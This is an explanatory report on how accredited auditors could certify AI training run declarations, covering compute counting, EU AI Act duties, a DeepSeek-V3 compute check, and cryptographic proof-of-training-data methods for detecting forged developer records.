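# Independent Auditors for AI Training Run Declarations

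## What an auditor of a training run declaration would certify

A training run declaration is a formal statement in which an AI developer tells an authority how much computing power a training run used, what data went into it, and other facts about the run. Declarations would matter most under a moratorium that banned training runs above a certain size but let an authority permit some of them on conditions. For example, the authority might permit one model for drug research, up to a fixed size and trained on listed data. The declaration would then be the authority's main evidence that the developer had kept to those conditions. Accredited private firms might check declarations, just as accountants check financial statements for people who cannot inspect a company's books themselves.

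### The run and the declaration

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, software feeds the model text or other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The software repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers call this stage pre-training. They then adjust the same parameters in shorter stages, called post-training, for example by using human ratings of the model's answers.

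Compute is the amount of calculation a training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 of them, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month.

Regulators count compute because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can know early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost and, roughly, capability. The study adds that the link to capability is weakening because better algorithms get more out of each operation and developers now gain a good deal from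 techniques applied after pre-training.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a declaration state the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves) and the basic architecture of the model. An inspector can use these to estimate total compute in more than one way and compare the results. For data, a declaration could use the existing list in EU law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which covers the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, cleaned and filtered it, and the number of data points.

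How much an auditor could certify depends on when the developer gives notice. Erben and colleagues propose that a developer give notice once it has settled how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training begins, again when training ends, and again when the model is final. The first notice is a plan, and an auditor could say only whether its assumptions look reasonable, because there are no records yet of what the chips did.

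### The vocabulary of an audit

An audit involves three parties. ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. Here they would be the developer, the auditor and the authority that relies on the auditor's opinion. Rival developers, foreign governments and the public would also read that opinion. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, so an audit does not inherently require the developer to choose its own auditor or pay it directly.

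An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. An authority permits a developer one run of up to 10^26 FLOP, provided that the training data contain no laboratory protocols for growing pathogens. The developer declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP and no such protocols in the data.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition of an international standard, defines the terms accountants use for work outside financial statements. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the result is free from material misstatement. For a training run declaration, the developer would add up its own FLOP and the auditor would test the total. If the auditor took the readings and calculated the total, the standard would class the work as a direct engagement.

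Either way, the auditor needs agreed rules for what to count. Erben and colleagues found no standardised method for measuring training compute across different architectures and ways of training. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The result in the invented case could depend on whether post-training counts. If the developer's 9 × 10^25 covers only pre-training, and post-training took the same share of the total as for R1, the whole run came to about 1.1 × 10^26 and broke the limit. Two honest auditors working from vague rules could certify opposite answers. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters, and list the exclusions.

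An auditor could give either **reasonable assurance** or **limited assurance**, and reasonable assurance is the stronger opinion. It rests on more extensive procedures and, according to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) from ICPAK, the Kenyan accountants' institute, ends in a positive form of conclusion, such as that in the auditor's opinion the run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach that conclusion, an auditor might match job records against chip and electricity records on dates the auditor chooses. Limited assurance rests on lighter procedures and ends in a negative form of conclusion, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Interviews with engineers and a check of the arithmetic might be enough to support it.

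Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, a lack of sufficient evidence is not an acceptable reason to downgrade an engagement from reasonable to limited assurance, so a developer cannot properly get the weaker opinion by withholding evidence. If the developer refuses to provide the logs, the auditor should qualify the opinion or, if a qualified opinion would not be enough for those relying on it, decline to give an opinion or resign.

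**Materiality.** An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the statement. If the developer undercounted by 5%, the true figure is about 9.5 × 10^25, which is still within the 10^26 limit, and the authority would probably act no differently. If the developer undercounted by 12%, the true figure exceeds the limit and the developer has broken the condition. The same 12% error on a declared 2 × 10^25 might not be material. Materiality can also depend on the kind of error rather than its size. A few hundred pathogen protocols in a dataset of billions of documents would be a tiny share of the data but plainly material. The materiality threshold is the same at every level of assurance because it depends on what readers need to know.

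**Accreditation** is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor is competent and impartial. Before letting a firm sign opinions on training runs, the body might give the firm's staff the logs of a run whose total compute it already knows and check whether they calculate the same figure. ISAE 3000 allows an accounting firm to bring in outside engineers, but the firm keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion.

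To be independent, an auditor should have no financial, personal or commercial tie that gives it a reason to please the company. ICAEW describes two less obvious threats to independence, self-review and familiarity. A firm that designed the developer's system for logging chip use would later be checking its own work. Familiarity grows when the same senior people audit the same client for years.

### Accuracy, undeclared runs and safety

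People who ask for audits of AI training may want to know whether the declared figures are accurate, whether the developer left out a run it should have declared, or whether the resulting model is safe. An auditor who attests to compute and data answers the first question.

Erben and colleagues treat the first two as separate problems that need different tools. To test a declared figure, they would compare different estimates of it or ask the cloud provider for records of the workload. To find undeclared runs, they suggest checking the identities of large cloud customers, registering big computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and examining models that perform suspiciously well for their supposed size. Most of these measures go beyond one developer's files, and some need legal powers that a private auditor would not have.

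Under ISAE 3000, misstatements include omissions, so if the developer in the invented case left a post-training stage out of its total, the auditor should treat that as an error in the declaration. But if the developer trained a second model on rented chips through a subsidiary, that run would not be part of the declaration, and an auditor hired to examine that one document could do flawless work without discovering it. Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same difficulty with undeclared sites. An authority could widen the auditor's task to cover everything the developer ran in a given year, but the auditor would still be searching the premises and accounts that the developer had disclosed.

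Certifying a declaration is even further from certifying that the model is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount and allocation of compute and the provenance of training data among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. It describes present techniques for reading a model's inner workings as inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. A developer could correctly declare every operation and document used to train a model that helps people do serious harm, or misreport those used to train a harmless one. Compute limits are a rough proxy for danger, even when an auditor has certified the amount of compute used.

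### The declaration duties in force

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest existing equivalent of a training run declaration. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one able to do a wide range of tasks competently, has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not ban training runs because of their size, but it places extra duties on the providers of these models, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

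Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (version consolidated on 27 July 2026), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and must include the information needed to show this. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, because developers allocate compute for large runs in advance. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has reported, it may designate the model itself.

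The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The documentation must cover the items in Annex XI, which include facts about the data, the compute used (for instance in FLOP), the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission may also set measurement methods to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", which would give auditors the criteria they need.

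These duties only partly match what an exempted run would require. A provider notifying under Article 52 has to show that its model has crossed a threshold, whereas a developer with an exemption would have to show that its run stayed below one. A provider that stops just short of 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone, though it must still include its compute figure in the documentation. It doesn't have to document the figure either if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public.

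Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though the European Commission gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments that postponed other parts of the Act concerned high-risk AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

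Neither article requires an outside party to certify the figures. The closest provision is the European Commission's *Article 92*, under which the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider, before appointing an expert, any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission may demand any level of access that the provider grants its own employees, including access to source code and model weights. These experts examine the model rather than the declaration, and the Commission doesn't have to appoint any.

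### Reasons for and against private auditors

The most obvious reason to use auditors from outside government is staffing. The EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Checking a declaration also takes people who can read a computing cluster's records and recognize when they look wrong, and private firms may be able to hire them more easily than a ministry can.

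Using an auditor would also help protect a developer's confidential information. The evidence behind a compute figure can reveal a model's architecture, and the evidence behind a data statement can reveal where the developer found its best material. An auditor could examine both and pass on only an opinion. The developer would still have to trust a firm that might later audit its competitors, so the auditor would need security that matches the sensitivity of the evidence. The EU rules on experts already require the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

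However, an auditor has a conflict of interest when the developer chooses and pays it, because it may lose the client if it reports a breach. An authority could choose and pay the auditor instead, and other industries have tested whether this makes reports more honest. Rival states may struggle to find a third party they all trust in the first place, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes.

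The other worry is that certification could give false comfort. ICAEW warns that a published assurance report may reach people who took no part in the engagement and do not fully understand its purpose. A newspaper reader who learns that an auditor has certified a training run could easily conclude that someone has found the model safe. Even the authority might rely too heavily on the opinion. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor must consider whether evidence is reliable, but may accept records as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise. An auditor who followed the standard could therefore give a clean opinion to a developer that had falsified its internal logs consistently enough.

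## DeepSeek-V3: checking a declared compute figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* said the numbers made Meta look wasteful with its chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many people began to suspect that the company had understated its costs.

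Outsiders could test DeepSeek's compute figure in much the way an auditor would begin, because the company published the size of the model, the amount of data, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran. It wasn't making a formal declaration to an authority.

### Two ways to calculate the compute

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate training compute in two ways and report both results. The European Commission (2025) also lists two approaches in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture.

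The parameter-based estimate uses facts about the model and its data:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per active parameter. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Engineers often write the total as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens.

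The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. An auditor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

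The hardware-based estimate uses facts about the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H800 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and about twice as many in 8-bit format. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit format but kept some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

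DeepSeek's technical report gives the hours, so an auditor can work out what utilisation would make the two formulas agree:

| Peak speed assumed | Most the chips could do in 2.664 million hours | Utilisation needed to reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion a second | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| 8-bit, slower version of the chip, 1,513 trillion a second | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 23% |
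| 8-bit, faster version of the chip, about 1,980 trillion a second | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 17% |

The middle row is close to the calculation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used the plug-in card version of the H800. DeepSeek's engineers later wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that they used the faster SXM version, which lowers the 8-bit result to 17%. An auditor would therefore need to know the chip's exact version as well as its name.

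Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. V3's utilisation is well inside that range when measured against the 16-bit peak and slightly below it when measured against the faster 8-bit peak. DeepSeek mixed the two formats, so the right comparison lies somewhere in between. Utilisation far above the range would suggest the developer had left out chip-hours. For example, the mistaken figure of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would require the chips to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, which is impossible. Utilisation far below the range might mean the chips had also done work the developer did not declare.

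Low utilisation can also have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI found one for V3. Each token has to reach eight experts, which are often on different chips. Epoch AI roughly calculated that one part of this traffic would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run if DeepSeek had sent all of it over the slower network without overlapping it with other work. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting, and thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

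### Different totals from the same run

Zhao and colleagues published further measurements that an auditor could use. They report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which almost exactly matches the earlier figure. They also give a figure of about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run.

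That total is 13% higher than the result of 6ND, mainly because the formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage. An auditor can count attention in two ways, because V3 predicts each token only from earlier ones and so uses only about half of the possible comparisons. Each chip averaged 385 trillion operations a second if the auditor counts only the comparisons V3 uses, or 432 trillion if the auditor counts all of them. The higher rate gives 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the whole run.

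So V3's pre-training has three defensible totals, and the highest is about a quarter above the lowest. The difference hardly matters for a model far below a threshold, but for an exempted run close to its limit, the authority's counting rules would have to specify how to treat attention.

The choice of peak speed could cause an even larger error. Zhao and colleagues calculated their 39% utilisation against the 16-bit peak. If an auditor saw that V3 used 8-bit training and multiplied 39% by the 8-bit peak, the total would double.

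*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate for V3, using its own general cost model. It predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the estimate uses a lower price for computing. An auditor could certify operations or chip-hours with more confidence than the dollar cost.

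### How much disagreement to accept

The parameter-based formula, 6ND, can be quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that it gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both calculations start from the model's design, so the difference doesn't measure how well either would match the hardware records.

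The two methods differ more from each other. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough information. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two, even though the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance.

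A test with a tenfold tolerance would catch only gross errors. If V3 had used three times the compute DeepSeek reported, it would have reached the EU threshold and still passed this test. A loose test may be enough for Erben and colleagues, who wanted to sort models by order of magnitude. But to certify that an exempted run stayed below a fixed limit, an auditor would have to explain a much smaller discrepancy.

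The study's method for combining the estimates would also need changing. Its main text tells regulators to use the geometric mean of the two figures, but its annex tells them to use the harmonic mean. With either average, a developer could lower the official total by understating just one estimate. Halving one lowers the geometric mean by 29%. An authority enforcing a limit might do better to use the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the difference.

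### Why matching figures cannot rule out fraud

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, because all the inputs come from the developer. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens using 5.33 million chip-hours, and had halved both numbers before publishing them. Both compute estimates would fall by half, so the implied utilisation would still be 35%, and the number of tokens per chip-hour would still look right.

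The hardware-based estimate may not be an independent check. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations each token requires. If an auditor puts the developer's utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the result still comes from the developer's token count and model design. An independent estimate would need measurements from the chips or from records kept by someone other than the developer.

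DeepSeek-V3's parameter count is easier to check than its token count. The company released the model's parameters, so anyone can count them. Epoch AI used the published configuration file to confirm that about 653 billion parameters belong to the experts that V3 selects between. Outsiders can't count the training tokens, and Epoch AI could only note that 14.8 trillion was in line with other models of this scale. Compute rises in direct proportion to tokens, so a developer could hide half of a run by misreporting the token count and the matching GPU hours.

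The model's performance is weak evidence too. People doubted DeepSeek partly because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice the compute but did worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to improvements in V3's architecture and possibly its data. A surprisingly good model is a reason to look at the developer's records, but better engineering could explain its performance.

### Records an auditor would ask for

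Erben and colleagues want developers to keep documentation for the facts they declare and for the method they used to estimate compute. An auditor would want to trace this documentation back to internal logs and to documents from outside the company.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, which list the jobs on each chip | How many chips worked on the run, and for how long | What each job calculated, and any work on other clusters |
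| Utilisation records | How busy the chips were, and when training stopped | Which program kept a chip busy if several shared it |
| Cloud invoices | How many chip-hours the developer bought | Whether the chips were idle, and any use of the developer's own chips |
| Energy data | Roughly how many chip-hours the site could have supplied | How much power went to other work at the same site |
| Saved model states | The model's size and its progress through training, and whether it grew out of an earlier model | How many tokens the developer used between two saved states |

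The records are more useful together. In the hypothetical case where DeepSeek halved its figures, it would also have had to remove half the chip-hours from the scheduler logs and make the saved model states fit a shorter run. The electricity bill would have been harder to falsify. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the declared pre-training run would have used about 2.7 gigawatt-hours and the actual run about 5.3. The auditor could compare the declaration with meter readings if the cluster were metered separately from the rest of the building.

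Erben and colleagues point out that current tools can't measure a chip's utilisation separately for each program. If a developer trains one model and serves another on the same chips, the utilisation records will show that the chips were busy but not how much of the work was training. The developer could avoid this by keeping the declared run on hardware used for nothing else.

The volume of logs is another difficulty. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. An auditor could accept averages for most of the run and examine the raw logs for a few days it chooses. A developer could alter raw logs too, so some researchers propose re-running parts of the training to check them. An auditor also has no automatic right to see raw logs, as METR's experience at OpenAI shows.

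### Confirmation from the cloud provider

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its own records for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to check declarations. The provider would report what kind of work the customer appeared to be doing and how much.

The arrangement of the hardware is a clue to the kind of work. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is probably training a large model. Closer measurements of cluster activity could help distinguish training from running a finished model. The provider can estimate the amount of computation by multiplying the cluster's peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or more precisely from the data traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues describe both results as upper bounds on the size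 of the training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other things.

Suppose a provider knew only that a customer had used 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, the figure given for V3. The run would have taken 1.9 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 20% of their 16-bit peak, or 1.1 × 10^25 if they ran at 60% of their faster 8-bit peak. The provider couldn't tell from this range whether the run had crossed the EU threshold, but it could confirm the hours, which the developer could otherwise understate.

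This confirmation is much weaker evidence if the provider and developer belong to the same company, since both have an interest in a low figure. DeepSeek calls the 2,048-chip cluster its own, and its $2 an hour is an assumed price, not one it was billed, so there may have been no outside provider to ask. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, would be easier to check. It used only cloud services for its research computing, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

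A developer can also split its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. The auditor would need confirmations from all of them, and would probably rely on the developer to name them. Providers may also refuse to share a customer's information. Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act lets the Commission demand it, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. One option they raise is for developers to voluntarily ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance. An authority that grants exemptions could make the provider's cooperation a condition of the permit.

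### What counts as part of the run

DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours consists of 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The company says its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

Some of those trials were large. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. The larger was similar in size to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. By the 6ND formula, training such a model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also needed 16-bit results for comparison.

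Erben and colleagues would also leave out such trials, because a discarded trial contributes nothing directly to the final model's parameters. Under a moratorium, however, a trial above the size limit would need its own exemption. An auditor should also check that the developer discarded the trial, because a developer could label a run as a trial and later build the final model from its parameters.

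Erben and colleagues' counting rule has a weakness when a developer combines existing models. In their example, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. By default, the rule counts only the compute of the largest of the ten, and they acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. For an exempted run, adding up the compute of all ten would be safer.

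**Synthetic data** is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce it if the developer could reuse the data for other models, just as they exclude preparing an ordinary dataset. They note that a recital of the AI Act instead lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. This compute is hard to establish afterwards because a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only the best one, and the finished dataset won't show how many answers the developer discarded.

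They would count the compute if the material is specific to the model in its current state, as when a model generates its own training material. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only about 10^11, so counting the training alone would miss more than 99% of the compute.

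DeepSeek's R1 raises the same issue. Its developers started from V3 and used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Epoch AI estimated that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute, with the main phase using 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This figure assumes that DeepSeek used 1,024 questions at each step, but Epoch AI warned that the true number might be half that, which would halve the estimate. An auditor with the internal logs could look up the actual number of questions.

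**Distillation** means training a model to imitate a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series. If V3 learned only from text written by that model, Erben and colleagues would treat the text as synthetic data and exclude it. If V3 learned from the probabilities that model gave to each possible next token, they would count the compute used to run the model, but not the compute used to train it. The stronger model may also run on another company's chips. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. The compute used to generate Claude's answers would not appear in MiniMax's logs.

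Continuous training makes it hard to tell where a run starts and ends, because the developer keeps updating one model instead of training a new one. If each update counted as a separate run, a developer could stay below any limit by splitting the training into smaller updates. R1, for example, would count as a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the total including V3's pre-training is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor would need to keep a running total of the compute used since the earliest version of the model.

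### DeepSeek's other chips and spending

The best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's resources is far larger than its figures for V3. In November 2024 Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, wrote on Twitter that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 50,000 for a year would cost almost $900 million.

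This doesn't contradict the claim that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints limited the network they built for V3 to just over 2,000 chips, but that describes one cluster rather than all the chips the company had. To contradict the declared figure, someone would need evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on more chips or more data than it declared.

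Patel's estimate contradicts the popular belief that DeepSeek built its models with about $6 million and 2,048 chips, and evidence from other companies also makes that unlikely. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, over slightly later periods. The estimates have wide margins of error, but the two Chinese companies' total spending comes from their IPO filings. If V3 had been DeepSeek's only release in a year and the same proportions applied, the company would have spent about $25 million to $58 million on research computing. It also released V2 in 2024, so the real amount was probably higher.

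If DeepSeek did have 50,000 such chips, it could have done about 24 pre-training runs the size of V3's in the same 54 days, and no one could tell from V3's figures whether it did.

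## Re-running parts of a training run to check declared data

Outsiders couldn't check how many tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. An auditor with the training data, the code and the model states saved during training could check more. Training is a calculation, so the auditor can repeat part of it and see whether training on the declared data turns one saved state into the next.

An auditor could more simply test only the finished model, using membership inference tests. These look for signs that a model has seen a particular text, such as unusually accurate predictions of its next words. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that the tests don't provide sound proof. Measuring how often a test wrongly indicates that a text was used would require trying it on the same model trained without that text, and retraining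 a large model to do this is impractical. Zhang, Das and colleagues make exceptions for specially planted texts and for passages that can be extracted from the model. These can show that a developer used a certain text, but an auditor also needs to know that the developer used no undeclared data.

### Committing to the records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can give an auditor the hash of a dataset without revealing the data. If the developer later hands over the files, the auditor can hash them and check whether they are the same files.

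For a large dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With a billion documents, the developer could reveal any one and prove it belonged to the committed set by supplying about 30 other hashes.

Hashes can also protect internal logs. If each day's log includes the hash of the previous day's log, and the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, the developer can't rewrite last month's chip-hours without changing every later hash, including those the auditor already has. But the figures could have been false when they were entered. As Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026), a valid hash doesn't show that the recorded computation took place. It only stops the developer from changing its records afterward, so the developer has to send the hash before it learns which records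 the auditor will check.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use the name proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), for any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor which data produced a model. Theirs works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
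2. During training, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals. The training between two saved states is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code, the settings and the saved states.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed, checks the starting parameters and data order against it, and checks that the last saved state is the declared model.
5. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment, lists the suspicious ones, and adds a few at random.
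6. The auditor re-trains each listed segment from its first saved state and compares the result with the next saved state.

Without the seed, a developer could work backwards from the finished model by choosing "random" starting parameters close to the final ones, or by constructing data that push the parameters towards the final ones. One model could then have two plausible histories, and it would seem to have been both trained and not trained on the same examples, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes. The seed would also expose a developer that left the first half of a run out of its declaration, because the declared run would start from a partly trained model.

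The main low-compute test relies on memorisation. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The advantage for each segment's data should therefore jump in the state saved right after that segment. The auditor can check this by running the saved states on a 1% sample of the data. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-training.

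### The attacks they tried

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved its state 18 times. They also tested the published saved states of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They then forged GPT-2 records in several ways:

| Forgery | How the auditor could detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another, to hide data used in the second | The parameters jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the data declared before it |
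| Inventing saved states by blending two real ones | The invented states don't show the usual memorisation |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment: 50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code | The parameters change more than in neighbouring segments, and re-training gives a different result |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data | Too many of the declared texts show no memorisation, so the auditor re-trains the segment |

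Re-training randomly chosen segments would probably miss a forgery that joins two runs, because only the segment containing the join is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore favours detecting it with tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment.

Undeclared additions are the hardest to catch. The memorisation test can't detect them because the auditor doesn't have the extra texts to test. Re-training exposed even the 5% addition, but the auditor has to pick the right segment to re-train. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. The developer could also skip some declared data to make room, so that the parameters move by a normal amount. Or it could temporarily use a lower learning rate than it declared, which makes each adjustment smaller.

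Their protocol also misses small direct edits to the parameters. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to text the model hasn't written yet. That would exclude the main phase of R1's post-training. The developer also has to trust the auditor with its data, code and model.

### Why identical training gives different numbers

Choi and colleagues let the re-trained segment differ slightly from the saved state, because even when the declaration is true, repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100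 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of chip divide them differently, so their results can differ slightly. Each training step starts from the results of the last, so these differences can grow until two runs that follow the same declaration produce noticeably different models.

A tolerance for these differences can also let a developer cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), cite several studies in which researchers forged records for an earlier scheme of this kind, and aim to remove the need for a tolerance. In their method, the developer calculates in 64-bit format and rounds the result of each layer of the model to 32 bits. Two chips usually disagree only in the digits that the rounding removes. Occasionally a value is so close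 to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip would round it up and the other down. In such cases, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip gave identical results. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

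Storage is a bigger obstacle. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 18 megabytes for each 512-token step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices per step. At the same rate per token, the log for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would fill about 300 terabytes.

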